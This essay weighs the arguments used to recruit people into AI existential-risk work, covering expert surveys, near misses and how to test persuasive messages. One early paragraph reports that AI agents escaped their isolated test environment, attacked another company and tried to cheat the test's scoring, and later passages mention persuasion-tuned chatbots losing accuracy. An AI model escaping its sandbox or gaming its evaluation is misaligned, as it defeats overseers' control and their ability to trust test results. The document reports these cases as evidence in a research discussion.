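AI Impacts lists three counterarguments. AI's goals may not be bad for people. Competence is only one form of power, and it may not beat all the others. And the premises seem to fit companies too, so someone who accepts the argument has to explain why companies haven't ended the world.

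The second premise was easier to believe when computers couldn't follow ordinary language. Current systems can describe what people want quite well, so the dispute is now about whether they will act on it. In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills, OpenAI's agents got out of their isolated environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face. According to SMARTmania, around 700 of them took part, mainly to find out how the test was scored and cheat it. Nobody at OpenAI wanted that, so the incident is some evidence for the second premise. It is weaker evidence for the conclusion, because cheating on a test falls far short of controlling the future.

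The argument from **catastrophic tools** doesn't need AI to have goals at all:

1. Some technologies other than AI would endanger humanity if anyone developed them.
2. AI will greatly speed up the development of harmful technologies.
3. AI will also put them within reach of many more people.
4. So the development of AI poses an existential risk.

The listed replies are that people may develop a terrible technology without ever using it, and that technologies able to cause extinction may not be feasible soon, even with advanced AI. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that supports the second premise, in which researchers took an AI system designed to find medicines and easily made it generate thousands of potential chemical weapons. But someone would still have to make the molecules, and it is hard to see how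 a chemical weapon could kill everyone. A reader who regards robot takeovers as science fiction may still find this argument plausible, because it involves only human malice.

The argument from **powerful black boxes** relies on ignorance:

1. Until now, people have developed technology largely by understanding how it works.
2. AI developers instead start from a random system and adjust it repeatedly towards the behaviour they want, without understanding the mechanisms that result.
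3. Systems that nobody understands are more likely to have unwanted effects.
4. If the systems are powerful, those effects may be catastrophic.

AI Impacts answers the first premise by noting that people have long used and improved biological products without understanding them deeply. Farmers, for example, bred wheat for thousands of years before anyone knew about genes. The other reply is that "more dangerous" doesn't mean dangerous enough to threaten humanity. That seems right, and it applies equally to the argument from large impacts. Both arguments give a reason for caution with a new technology, but neither is enough to support an estimate of 1 per cent.

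Grace doesn't treat the case as settled either. She had earlier published her own list of gaps in it, AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, and said that somebody may be able to fill them.

### Taking the experts' word for it

A reader can accept the tenth argument without following any of the others. Its premises are that certain people are best placed to judge the risk and that they think it substantial. The choice of people matters a great deal, because estimates vary more than tenfold between groups. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, a snapshot of the list from August 2024, gives 0.4 to 5 per cent as typical medians for different groups.

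AI Impacts ran the largest recent survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, its researchers wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them. Asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, respondents gave a median of 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent a year earlier, and a mean of 18.3 per cent. When three versions of the question were combined, 51 per cent of respondents put the chance at at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent put it at 25 per cent or higher.

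In September 2026, after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned, several individuals made statements about the risk from AI. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, and *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects other statements. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* summarises a newspaper's survey of 50 Nordic researchers and experts. The figures in these articles refer to different things, even though they look comparable.

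| Who | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 | Extinction or similarly permanent loss of power | No date | Median 10% |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Extinction | Next ten years | Over 10% |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Extinction | No date | About 50% |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI (as reported) | Extinction | Three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% |
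| Three mathematics professors in the Nordic survey | Extinction or comparable permanent loss of control | Before 2050 | 60–80% |

The professors were the most pessimistic people in the Nordic survey. Others considered the risk low and the evidence very weak, and a third group thought too little is known to make any estimate.

Insiders' testimony is weaker evidence because people who think AI is harmless seldom take jobs making it safe. SMARTmania describes a series of video interviews with insiders, including Irving and Nanda, by the non-profit Palisade Research. Palisade admits that it found its interviewees through its own contacts and that safety teams are overrepresented. One interviewee, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, told viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI laboratory pays her. That worry applies less to Coxon, who gave up his job. He insists that the fear is "not a marketing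 stunt", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

The survey reaches a broader group, but only a tenth of those invited replied. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, declined to take part in the previous round, in 2023, because he thought many of its questions came from the perspective of people who already fear AI. If many people declined the latest round for the same reason, its answers exaggerate the field's concern. Staff at the leading AI companies publish less than they used to and are probably underrepresented, which biases the answers in the other direction. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace, who has led all four rounds of the survey, argues that misunderstandings have made its methods look less robust than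 they are.

Even a perfect sample wouldn't solve the problem that nobody has a record of successfully forecasting this kind of event. Respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2042, but an even chance of being able to take over every occupation only by 2098. The researchers who ran the survey can't fully explain the 56-year gap. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that 10 per cent within a decade is not an unreasonable estimate, and said in the same interview that "nobody knows how to estimate it".

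Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, notes that the lower quartile of the survey's answers is 1 per cent and the upper quartile 25 per cent, and complains that a field this divided gives non-experts nothing to trust. The disagreement matters less for Nanda's argument than it would for setting insurance premiums, because the argument requires only that the risk exceed 1 per cent. About three quarters of the respondents put it at least that high. One of Hanania's readers replied that a 2 per cent chance and a 17 per cent chance call for much the same policy. But the survey question includes loss of power as well as extinction and has no time limit, so the 1 per cent threshold is easier to meet there than in Nanda's argument.

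Experts can also give their views on what should be done. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. An answer like this gives a lay reader more guidance than a probability does, but it doesn't show whether the reader could help.

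### Near misses

Advocates can point to past events as evidence of nuclear and biological risks. In November 1979 American air-defence computers showed a massive Soviet attack because somebody had fed a training scenario into the live system. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported American missiles that didn't exist, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided that the alarm was false. In 1978, a year after the last natural case of smallpox, a medical photographer in Birmingham died of the disease, which she had apparently caught from a laboratory in her building. An influenza strain that spread worldwide in 1977 was so similar to one from the 1950s that many virologists suspect it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial.

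Stories like Petrov's are concrete and easy to understand without any theory, but they are ambiguous. His decision can be read as evidence that his judgment alone prevented a war, or that the system had a sensible man in place and other checks in case he got it wrong.

Near misses also support a lower estimate of extinction risk than they seem to. Suppose an alarm as serious as Petrov's happens once every ten years, and each has a 1-in-50 chance of starting a nuclear war. The chance of war is then 0.2 per cent a year, or about 18 per cent over a century, which is frighteningly high. But if one such war in a hundred would lead to extinction, the chance of extinction from such a war is still less than 0.2 per cent a century. The Birmingham outbreak killed one person. Near misses are therefore good evidence of catastrophic risk but rather poor evidence of existential risk, and an honest writer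 would have to say which risk they mean.

### What one more person adds

Suppose the reader now accepts Nanda's 1 per cent. The benefit of one more career depends on how much of the risk the field can remove and on how many people are already in it. Effective altruists call these tractability and neglectedness. A crude estimate of the lives that one extra person saves is

expected deaths × share of the risk that doubling the field would remove ÷ number of people now in the field.

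With 80 million expected deaths and some invented values for the rest, the answers are:

| People now in the field | Doubling it removes 10% of the risk | Doubling it removes 0.1% of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 16,000 lives each | 160 lives each |
| 5,000 | 1,600 lives each | 16 lives each |

For comparison, someone who stays in an ordinary job and gives $4,300 a year to proven health charities for forty years saves about 40 lives, at the cost per life that Scott Alexander's figures imply. Three of the four cells are higher than that. The reader has accepted the same risk in all four, so they need more than an argument for its probability to decide what to do.

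Neglectedness is the claim that the field is small. In the discussion under Nanda's post in 2022, one participant thought it "totally sufficient" that fewer than 500 people worldwide were working on a problem with a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction. For comparison, AI Impacts' survey had nearly 20,000 addresses. The claim is weaker now. For most of the past two years, people who predicted an AI catastrophe seemed to be losing the debate, according to a Bloomberg analysis relayed by Insider.gr. But since then the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed a slower pace, and the Los Angeles Times describes policymakers from Washington to Sacramento racing to impose new rules.

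Despite this attention, the number of people doing the work could still be small. That number is hard to define, since an engineer who trains a chatbot to refuse questions about nerve gas may or may not count. Even so, a recruiter who repeats the 2022 figure in late 2026 is probably overstating the case. By the formula above, each newcomer contributes a tenth as much if the field is ten times larger. Work on other risks, or on less fashionable parts of AI safety, may still be as neglected as the whole field was. But sometimes a problem is neglected because nobody has found anything useful to do about it.

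People who agree about the danger disagree about how to reduce it. A critic commenting on Nanda's post objected that an important problem is not enough without a good plan for making it smaller. The critic added that many people in the field doubt that most of what is called AI safety research reduces the risk, and fear that careless work on AI or biology increases it. The Palisade interviews show this disagreement clearly. Nanda stays at Google DeepMind because he believes his work there directly lowers the risk, and says he would otherwise leave. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thinks AI needs real government oversight. Irving thinks the companies exaggerate their coordination problem and could simply stop on their own. A student who trusts all three about the danger still doesn't know whether to apply for a job at an AI lab, in government or with a campaign.

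The argument from **personal fit** is that a particular reader has the skills the field lacks. Unlike the others in this group, it becomes false when an organisation sends it to everyone. The reader's contribution depends on how they compare with whoever would otherwise get the job. If the employer would have hired someone nine-tenths as good, the reader contributes a tenth of what the job achieves, plus whatever the other applicant goes on to do instead. Applicants can't observe either part, and recruiters have an incentive to flatter them.

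Other reasons have little to do with saving the world. The work may be intellectually absorbing, well paid or respected among one's friends, and jobs may be open. Nanda admitted that intellectual satisfaction and the people around him motivated him more easily than the thought of a small chance of disaster. Advocates seem slightly embarrassed by such reasons, but these reasons indicate what the person would do day to day, which the moral ones don't. The attractive job may not be the useful one, though. Somebody who joins because neural networks are fascinating might find it just as fascinating to make them more powerful. A claim that jobs are available can also go out of date in a month, which makes it awkward to print and hard to test.

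**Co-benefits** are the good that the work does even if no existential catastrophe was ever going to happen. Faster vaccine development and cleaner indoor air, for example, would save lives in ordinary epidemics. This argument helps persuade readers who can't bear the thought that their whole career might prove unnecessary. It applies only when the same measures serve both purposes, and often they don't. A sealed refuge that could keep a few thousand people alive does nothing about influenza. A reader who cares mainly about influenza would do better to work on it directly.

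### Objections that keep people away

Some objections dispute the probability, such as the claim that there is plenty of time because AI has disappointed before and human-level systems are far off. *Rebutting Skeptical Arguments About AI Existential Risks*, by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt, replies that progress has been fast and that safety research needs a long lead even if the danger is distant. AI Impacts' surveys support the claim about fast progress. In the 2016 survey, researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at everything by 2061, and in the latest survey that date was 2042. The argument for starting early is weaker for anyone choosing a career, since research done decades ahead may be about the wrong kind of system.

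Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct three more objections from newspapers and blogs. They are not neutral, since one of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, but they do lay out each objection's premises.

The *checkpoints* objection is that people will have many chances to stop a dangerous AI. They can decline to build it, keep it away from weapons, avoid a fully automated economy that would let it keep running without people, or switch it off. Swoboda and colleagues reply that the later chances would help little, because a superintelligence could earn money on financial markets, manipulate public opinion and find its own resources. This almost follows from their definition of a superintelligence as far better than people at practically everything, including persuasion. Their reply gives no reason to change their minds to people who doubt that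 such a system will exist. It also leaves open the earliest checkpoint, not building the system, but somebody has to act on it, so the objection is more a reason to go into AI policy than a reason to stay away.

The argument from *human frailty* reverses the co-benefits argument: AI threatens humanity only through human failings such as haste, greed and carelessness, and there are good reasons to curb those failings anyway, so hardly anyone needs to study AI takeover as such. Swoboda and colleagues answer that society can do both, and that researchers may have to study takeover scenarios to learn which failings matter. They add that if every possible mistake counts as human frailty, the first premise is trivially true.

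The *distraction* objection, the most familiar of the three, is that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms such as biased decisions, false information and loss of privacy. It is said to do this by inflating hype and investment, letting technology executives dominate policy while they argue for regulating themselves, allowing companies to steer discussion towards the future, and leading politicians to legislate for systems that don't exist. Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for the objection, though they accept that there may be some trade-offs. They argue that the success of ChatGPT explains the investment more simply, and that executives in other industries dominated policy without any talk of extinction. They also point out that California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. This last example is weaker than it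 looks, because a bill takes up much of a legislature's time before a governor can veto it.

Experts' worries about AI are spread across several kinds of risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose the three AI risks, out of 24, that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks (26.8 per cent), followed by concentration of power (23.5), disinformation (22.1), and dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality (21.6 each). Answers about the next five years can't settle how to weigh those harms against extinction, but they suggest that concern about extreme risks hasn't crowded out everything else.

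Experimenters can test whether reading about extinction makes the public care less about present harms, and they have. Even if the public cares about both, the objection still applies to someone choosing a career. A society can spend more on preventing extinction and on fixing biased algorithms at once, but a lawyer who spends forty years on one isn't available for the other. She needs to know which would gain more from her work, and that depends on the estimates of tractability and neglect, which the experts' surveys don't cover.

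## What makes an argument worth testing?

Advocates can choose among about twenty arguments: six moral reasons, ten arguments about AI, and several about near misses and what one more person would add. Showing each argument to a different group of 1,000 people would take about 20,000 participants. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) assumes a price of $2.50 per participant for testing political advertisements. At that price, the test would cost about $50,000, not counting the work of writing the texts and analysing the answers. Recruiting potential researchers would probably cost more, since there are fewer of them. Most organisations therefore have to leave some arguments out, and five criteria can help them decide which.

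### Five criteria

An organisation should test an argument only if it would use the argument after a win, since otherwise the result is wasted. Its staff must therefore be able to defend the premises to a well-informed critic. Most groups in the field could defend the argument that an engineered pandemic could kill the reader's family, as long as the text says "could". Many of them could not defend the argument that a one-in-a-billion chance of saving 10^30 future people outweighs everything else. Anyone could use that argument to demand money for almost any project, and even Ord, who cares a great deal about future people, felt there was a trick in it. Listing premises and counterarguments, as AI Impacts does, makes it easier to find an indefensible premise before paying for participants.

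The result should also be uncertain. The argument from a debt to past generations meets this standard, because it might win over people who dislike talk of 10^16 future lives, or it might strike everybody as quaint. An appeal to prepare for exploding stars does not, because we can safely predict that hardly anyone would change career over it. Grace and Young explain on the AI Impacts blog that they began polling Americans partly because they wondered whether the arguments they found least compelling would also fail with other people. That is a good reason to run a test, since people who have thought about a subject for years are unusual readers.

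Two candidate arguments should differ in a premise, not only in wording. The argument about the loss of future generations differs from the one about the deaths of people now alive because it also requires the premise that it is bad if good lives never begin. Appeals to care about "the unborn" and about "future generations" differ only in wording. Americans might well react differently to the two phrases, because "the unborn" brings abortion to mind. Knowing that would help someone editing a leaflet, but it wouldn't show whether concern for future people persuades. Partial overlap, as among the ten AI arguments, is also a problem. Someone who already accepts that AI systems will pursue goals that are bad for people has less to learn from the comparison with a second species.

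An argument is worth testing only if someone would act differently depending on the result. A university group deciding whether to open its first meeting with future generations or with the danger within the students' own lifetimes could use a test of the argument from future generations. Personal fit fails this criterion, because a careers adviser will discuss whether an applicant suits a job whatever an experiment finds. The university group can check whether its test meets the criterion by writing down beforehand what it would do after each possible result. If it would do the same thing every time, it should spend the money for the test on something else.

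Finally, the study must be able to detect a difference large enough to be useful. The argument about deaths of people now alive meets this condition if a charity wants it for a page with 100,000 visitors, since there are plenty of people to test it on and even a small gain across that many visitors is useful. An argument written for the 200 specialists in some branch of virology doesn't meet it, because if 3 per cent of them would respond to one text and 4 per cent to another, that is six people against eight, a difference too small for any experiment to detect.

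Small differences can also disappear in a second test. *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors* describes tests from early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants rated several messages as more persuasive than a control message. In a further test, four of these each increased people's intention to follow health advice compared with seeing no message, but none consistently did better than a standard public health message. One that appealed to reciprocity had looked promising, but it showed no significant effect when the researchers repeated the study about two weeks later. They couldn't tell whether the earlier result was due to chance or Americans had since made up their minds. Ratings need particular care, since people in AI Impacts' poll found even a control argument compelling.

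### The value of knowing the winner

Suppose an organisation wants readers to sign up for an introductory course. Before testing any arguments, it models each argument's true sign-up rate as an independent draw from a normal distribution with a mean of 3 per cent and a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. If it picks an argument at random, it can expect 3 per cent of readers to sign up.

Knowing which of two arguments is better increases the expected number of sign-ups. If the arguments' effects are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, the gap between them has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41 points. The average size of the gap, regardless of which argument is ahead, is 1.41 × √(2/π), or about 1.13 points. The better argument is on average half of this above the mean, so choosing it adds about 0.56 points, or 56 sign-ups per 10,000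 readers. The best of ten arguments is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing it adds about 154 sign-ups per 10,000 readers.

These figures assume that the test measures each rate exactly. A real test estimates the rates from samples, so it sometimes picks the wrong argument. If the sampling error in each estimate has standard deviation s, and the true rates have standard deviation σ, the expected gain is multiplied by σ/√(σ² + s²). s is about 0.54 percentage points with 1,000 readers per argument and about 1.7 with 100.

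| Extra sign-ups per 10,000 later readers | Two arguments | Ten arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect test | 56 | 154 |
| 1,000 test readers per argument | 50 | 135 |
| 100 test readers per argument | 29 | 78 |

A rough test of ten arguments is worth more here than a perfect test of two. The rough test needs only 1,000 readers, and if the organisation instead divided them between two arguments, it would gain about 45 sign-ups. Finding more good arguments may therefore be a better use of time than measuring two favourites precisely, at least for an organisation that only wants to choose well and doesn't need to prove that its choice is best. There may be more to find. One reader of AI Impacts' list who worries about AI said that none of the ten arguments explained that worry very well, and voted for "you're not done finding arguments".

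A test adds less if the organisation already has good reason to expect one argument to do better. Suppose it expects one argument to get 3 per cent of readers to sign up and another to get 2 per cent, each with the same uncertainty as before. A perfect test then adds only 20 sign-ups per 10,000 readers, because it usually confirms the choice the organisation would have made without it. If the expected gap is 2 percentage points, the test adds only 5 sign-ups.

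The size of the audience matters just as much. Testing two arguments, each on 1,000 people, costs $5,000 in total at the price above. If 10,000 people later read the winner, the 50 extra sign-ups cost $100 each, which might be worth it if some of those people end up working in the field. If only 500 people read it, the test yields two or three extra sign-ups at about $2,000 each.

The standard deviation of 1 point is invented, but evidence from political advertising makes it look reasonable. Hewitt and colleagues analysed all 617 video advertisements for or against a candidate that American campaigns had tested on one commercial platform in 2018 and 2020. The tests comprised 146 experiments with more than 500,000 respondents. After removing the variation due to chance, they found that the standard deviation of the true effects was about half the average effect. If 1 per cent of readers would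 sign up for the course after a text with no argument in it, the average effect of an argument is 2 points, and the same ratio would give a standard deviation of 1 point. The effects of arguments about human extinction might vary either more or less than those of advertisements for Democrats.

They also simulated how much a campaign should spend on tests. With the variation they observed between advertisements, the best share was 10 to 13 per cent of the media budget, but it was zero when advertisements hardly differed. Testing gained a campaign with $1 million another 1,581 votes on top of about 5,000, and a campaign with $5 million another 15,197 on top of about 25,000. The simulations allow for imperfect tests, but they assume that an advertisement twice as effective as another in a survey is also twice as effective on voters at home, which nobody has properly checked.

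### Can advocates guess the winner?

If people in the field could predict which arguments persuade, they wouldn't need to test them. After its pilot studies of names and descriptions, Rethink Priorities set up six questions on Manifold, a website where people bet on predictions, to see whether outsiders could have predicted the results.

| Question | Market's favourite | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do the British like "effective giving" or "AI safety" more? | Effective giving (72%) | AI safety |
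| Do the British like "effective altruism" or "global catastrophic risk reduction" more? | Effective altruism (67%) | Global catastrophic risk reduction |
| Do the British like "effective giving" or "pandemic preparedness" more? | Effective giving (62%) | Pandemic preparedness |
| Would more of the British like to learn about "AI safety" or "pandemic preparedness"? | Pandemic preparedness (67%) | AI safety |
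| Do Americans like the term "existential security" or "global catastrophic risk reduction" more? | Global catastrophic risk reduction (67%) | Global catastrophic risk reduction |
| Do Americans like the term "longtermism" or "existential risk reduction" more? | Existential risk reduction (70%) | Existential risk reduction |

The markets got two of the six right, when their own probabilities implied about four. Rethink Priorities had included only differences it already knew to be statistically significant, so near ties don't explain the misses. But with only six questions, someone tossing a coin would get two or fewer right about a third of the time. The first three misses also look like the same mistake, since the bettors each time expected the British to prefer a general idea about doing good over work on a risk, and all three answers came from the same survey. Rethink Priorities suggests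 that setting up more markets before the results are known would be a stronger test.

Research on politics provides much more data. In *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public* (2024), Broockman, Kalla and colleagues measured the effects of 172 messages about 21 issues, then asked 1,524 political practitioners and 21,247 laypeople to predict them. Both groups did barely better than chance. Laypeople expected larger effects on average, but once the researchers adjusted for this, practitioners did not predict the effects meaningfully better. Long experience of designing messages didn't help, and neither did expertise on the issue.

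General style rules don't seem to help much either. Hewitt and colleagues had assistants code the advertisements for features that academics and campaigners consider important, such as anger, new facts, testimonials and the speaker's sex. In 39 comparisons, only pushiness had a significant effect in the same direction in every type of election where they tested it. Pushier advertisements made people like the candidate more in both sets of 2020 races, but didn't consistently win votes. Some features that predicted success in 2018 didn't in 2020, so an organisation that copies last year's winning style may do no better than guessing.

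Two other studies found more skill in experts' forecasts. *Politicizing mask-wearing* compared forecasts for seven messages meant to encourage Americans to wear masks. Academics and practitioners were more accurate than laypeople, and the forecasts correlated with the results, although every group overestimated the effects. In *Academics Are More Specific, and Practitioners More Sensitive, in Forecasting Interventions*, Chu, Voelkel and colleagues (2024) studied attempts to strengthen support for democracy. They found that academics were better at recognising what wouldn't work and practitioners at recognising what would.

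So expert judgement probably has some value, but how much depends on the subject, and none of these studies is about career arguments. In the example with ten arguments, suppose the organisation's forecasts have a correlation of 0.1 with the true sign-up rates. Choosing the argument with the highest forecast then adds about 15 sign-ups per 10,000 readers, a tenth of what a perfect test would add. Forecasts that weak don't justify skipping a test or dropping an argument just because colleagues expect it to lose, though an appeal about exploding stars is an extreme case.

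### Does testing reward bad arguments?

An organisation that picks whichever argument persuades the most people may choose a bad one. Suppose three of ten candidate arguments have a false premise. If falsehood makes no difference to their appeal, one of the three will win 30 per cent of the time. But someone who makes up a premise can choose whatever sounds best. If that raises their average sign-up rate by one percentage point, and everything else is as in the earlier example, one of the three will win about 70 per cent of the time.

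Two studies suggest that people do not reliably see through false arguments. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and then had a chatbot argue for it or against it. With an ordinary version of GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.9 when it argued against. Fact-checking classed 91 per cent of the theories as false, so truth gave no clear advantage on average, although the largest changes of mind were more often towards disbelief. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had advisers argue for right or wrong answers to reasoning questions. Advisers arguing for the right answer did better than those arguing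 for a wrong one only when participants were already confident in their own answers.

Selecting for persuasion can also make a text less accurate without anyone intending it. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 British adults in which chatbots argued for political positions. For some of the chatbots, a second model chose each reply from a dozen or more candidates, picking the one it predicted would be most persuasive. Among the openly available models, this increased persuasion by 2.3 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2. The falsehoods seem to have been a by-product of making more claims. When the researchers told one chatbot to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

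The remedy is to check the premises before the test and drop any argument that fails. In the example, this leaves seven candidates, the best of which brings in 135 extra sign-ups per 10,000 readers. If the false arguments have no special appeal, the organisation loses only 19 sign-ups by leaving them out. If they do, it loses more, but an honest organisation shouldn't want recruits who joined because of something it knows to be false. There is some evidence that requiring accurate claims weakens the case for false conclusions more than the case for true ones. When Costello and colleagues told the chatbot to use only accurate claims, it raised belief in the theories it promoted by 4.6 points, less than before, but still lowered belief in those it argued against by about 11. Part of the change came from conversations in which the chatbot stopped promoting the theory and argued against it.

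The chatbot achieved the remaining 4.6 points mostly by arranging true claims misleadingly. A leaflet about Petrov's false alarm could be accurate in every detail and still leave readers thinking that humanity had been minutes from extinction. The check should therefore cover what a typical reader will conclude as well as whether each sentence is true.

The discussion of Wim's survey on the Effective Altruism Forum includes a small example of such a check. The commenter who pointed out that not every catastrophe would make everyone suffer was reluctant to promote any argument that didn't seem robust, and also objected to two other arguments. The commenter said that humanity may not be "the universe's only chance at knowing itself", because aliens could exist or another intelligent species could evolve on Earth, and that "better healthcare infrastructure" is a misleading name for what work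 on biological risks would build. Wim replied that the form gave only the gist of each argument, changed the claim about the universe to "what could be the universe's only chance", and offered to replace the healthcare argument with another co-benefit.

All this happened before anyone had answered a survey, and it cost nothing. The careful versions are also less dramatic, so if Wim had tested the original claim about the universe and an organisation had then printed the corrected one, the result might not have applied. Researchers should test the version that somebody would be willing to publish.

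Some people in the field worry that its arguments have already spread by selection and not on merit. Those who find an argument convincing join and repeat it, while those who see a flaw go and do something else, so the flaw gets less attention than it deserves. This can happen without any experiments, but testing could speed it up, because an organisation can replace a text in a week based on a test result. Costello and colleagues' last study offers some reassurance. Participants also wrote a mock social media post about the theory they had discussed with a chatbot. After a chatbot argued against the theory, the share who would publicly post against it rose by 22 points. When chatbots argued for it, three of the four models tested raised private belief by 16 points or more, but the share who would post in favour rose by less than 9 points with each of them. The fourth, GPT-5.2, mostly argued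 against the theories despite its instructions, and both belief and posts in favour fell. People may be more careful about what they pass on than about what they believe, at least when the claim could embarrass them.

Rethink Priorities answers the objection by saying that tests can help advocates state their core principles in terms people understand, and avoid putting people off needlessly. This is convincing when the tests compare wordings, but less so when they compare arguments. If readers think "existential" refers to French philosophy, changing the word doesn't hide what advocates believe. But if an organisation's staff care mainly about future generations, and it talks only about the reader's family because that tested better, it makes its beliefs harder to see. Ord's approach in *The Precipice* seems defensible, since he offers several reasons he considers good and says which one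 moves him most. An organisation could likewise lead with the argument that tests best, provided it thinks that argument is a good reason and doesn't hide the others.

The objection can also go too far. In *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, Stafford argues that people who regard all persuasion as manipulation denigrate the voters who are persuaded, and points out that facts and evidence tend to be what persuades people. Hackenburg and colleagues' results support his point about evidence. Chatbots instructed to give facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for chatbots simply instructed to be persuasive. Tailoring appeals to people's moral values worked less well than either. But the emphasis on information also made the most persuasive chatbots less accurate, so somebody still has to check the facts.

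### Side effects on readers

An argument can be true, persuasive and still bad for the people who read it. A leaflet about the death of the reader's parents and friends, for instance, could distress the reader. In the example with two arguments, the better one persuades 356 of 10,000 readers to sign up, while the other 9,644 have read about their families dying and may not benefit. Direct evidence on how upsetting these texts are, or for how long, seems to be lacking, but a researcher could collect some by asking participants how they feel right after reading and again a week later.

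The evidence on fatalism is no better. A reader whose estimate of the risk rises from 1 per cent to 50 per cent, and who learns of nothing that would lower it, might reasonably decide to enjoy the time that is left. A test that measured only estimates of the risk would count this reader as a success, even though they would be unwilling to apply for a job. Public campaigns on other subjects may have backfired. *Endorsements vs. information* cites a radio programme's review of American anti-drug messages from the 1980s. The review found no good evidence that the messages changed behaviour, and suggested that making drugs seem illicit may have led more teenagers to try them. This evidence is second-hand and concerns a different problem, but it is a reason to check whether an argument has the opposite of its intended effect.

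There is experimental evidence for lost trust, though not about existential risk. Jones and colleagues had people discuss a series of five questions with a chatbot that was always right, always wrong or right half the time. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the reliable chatbot 67 per cent of the time and the unreliable one 21 per cent. Trust started high and fell as participants saw the chatbot's mistakes. Without that feedback, the chatbot that was always wrong persuaded participants 48 per cent of the time, and the one that was always right 38 per cent.

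If readers treat organisations in the same way, exaggeration will harm an organisation most when readers can soon check the claim. An exaggerated claim that only 500 people work on AI risk, or that jobs are plentiful, can embarrass a recruiter within a month. A claim that the risk of extinction is 30 per cent this century may never embarrass anyone, because nobody will see the correct answer in time, so an organisation can't rely on its readers to catch such a mistake.

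Recruits may also leave if they were persuaded by a weak premise that turns out to be false, as MacAskill warned about people who join only because they expect dangerous AI soon. Such departures could easily cancel the benefit of a test. On average, the better of two arguments brings in 356 people per 10,000 readers and the worse one 244, so the advantage disappears if 31 per cent of the first group later leave and nobody in the second does.

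The nearest evidence comes from Costello and colleagues, who corrected participants' beliefs after their experiments. In the first experiment, a chatbot with its safeguards removed raised belief in a conspiracy theory by 13.6 points. The researchers then told participants that it had misled them, and another chatbot rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below its starting level. A recruit who discovers that a leaflet was wrong might likewise end up more sceptical than someone who never read it. But those participants heard the rebuttal within minutes, and nearly all the theories were false. Someone who has spent two years in the field has colleagues, skills and perhaps better reasons to stay. An organisation could learn more by showing new recruits the best objection to the argument that persuaded them to join and asking whether they still want the job.

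## What should count as being persuaded?

Before testing an argument, researchers have to decide which answer or action will count as success. They could ask readers if they liked the text, which takes a few seconds, or find out a year later what those readers do for a living. The table lists nine possible measures, ordered roughly from the easiest to collect to the most informative.

| Measure | What it captures | How it can mislead |
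|---|---|---|
| Liking | Whether the text pleases readers or puts them off | Readers can like a text that contains no argument, and dislike one that changes their mind |
| Perceived persuasiveness ("How compelling was it?") | Readers' judgement of the text | They may be rating its style, or agreeing with what they already thought |
| Stated probability of a catastrophe | Belief that the danger is real | The numbers depend on how people enter them, and someone can believe in the danger without wanting to act |
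| Priority against other causes | Whether readers would put this problem ahead of others | Ranking causes costs the reader nothing |
| Wish to learn more | Curiosity | Polite people say yes, and so do people who hope to refute the argument |
| Click or sign-up | A small real action | A vague or sensational text may attract people who leave at once |
| Career intent | Whether readers see a step that they themselves might take | Many people who intend to act never do |
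| Application | An action that costs the reader time | Few people apply, and some of them are unsuitable |
| Work in the field a year later | What the recruiter ultimately wants | Numbers are tiny, the wait is long, and researchers lose track of people |

Most tests use measures such as survey questions, because every participant can answer a question but perhaps one reader in several hundred will apply for anything. This is a sensible compromise if the argument that does best on survey questions would also lead to the most applications.

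Better questions can remove some of the problems. Someone who rates causes from 1 to 7 can give existential risk a 6 and hospitals, schools and malaria a 7 each. If they instead have to divide £100 of public money among the four, they can give more to existential risk only by giving less to another cause, though none of the money is their own. Researchers can also learn more from asking "Would you like to learn more?" if they offer a ten-minute article on the next screen and count who finishes it.

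### A poll in which the music argument did well

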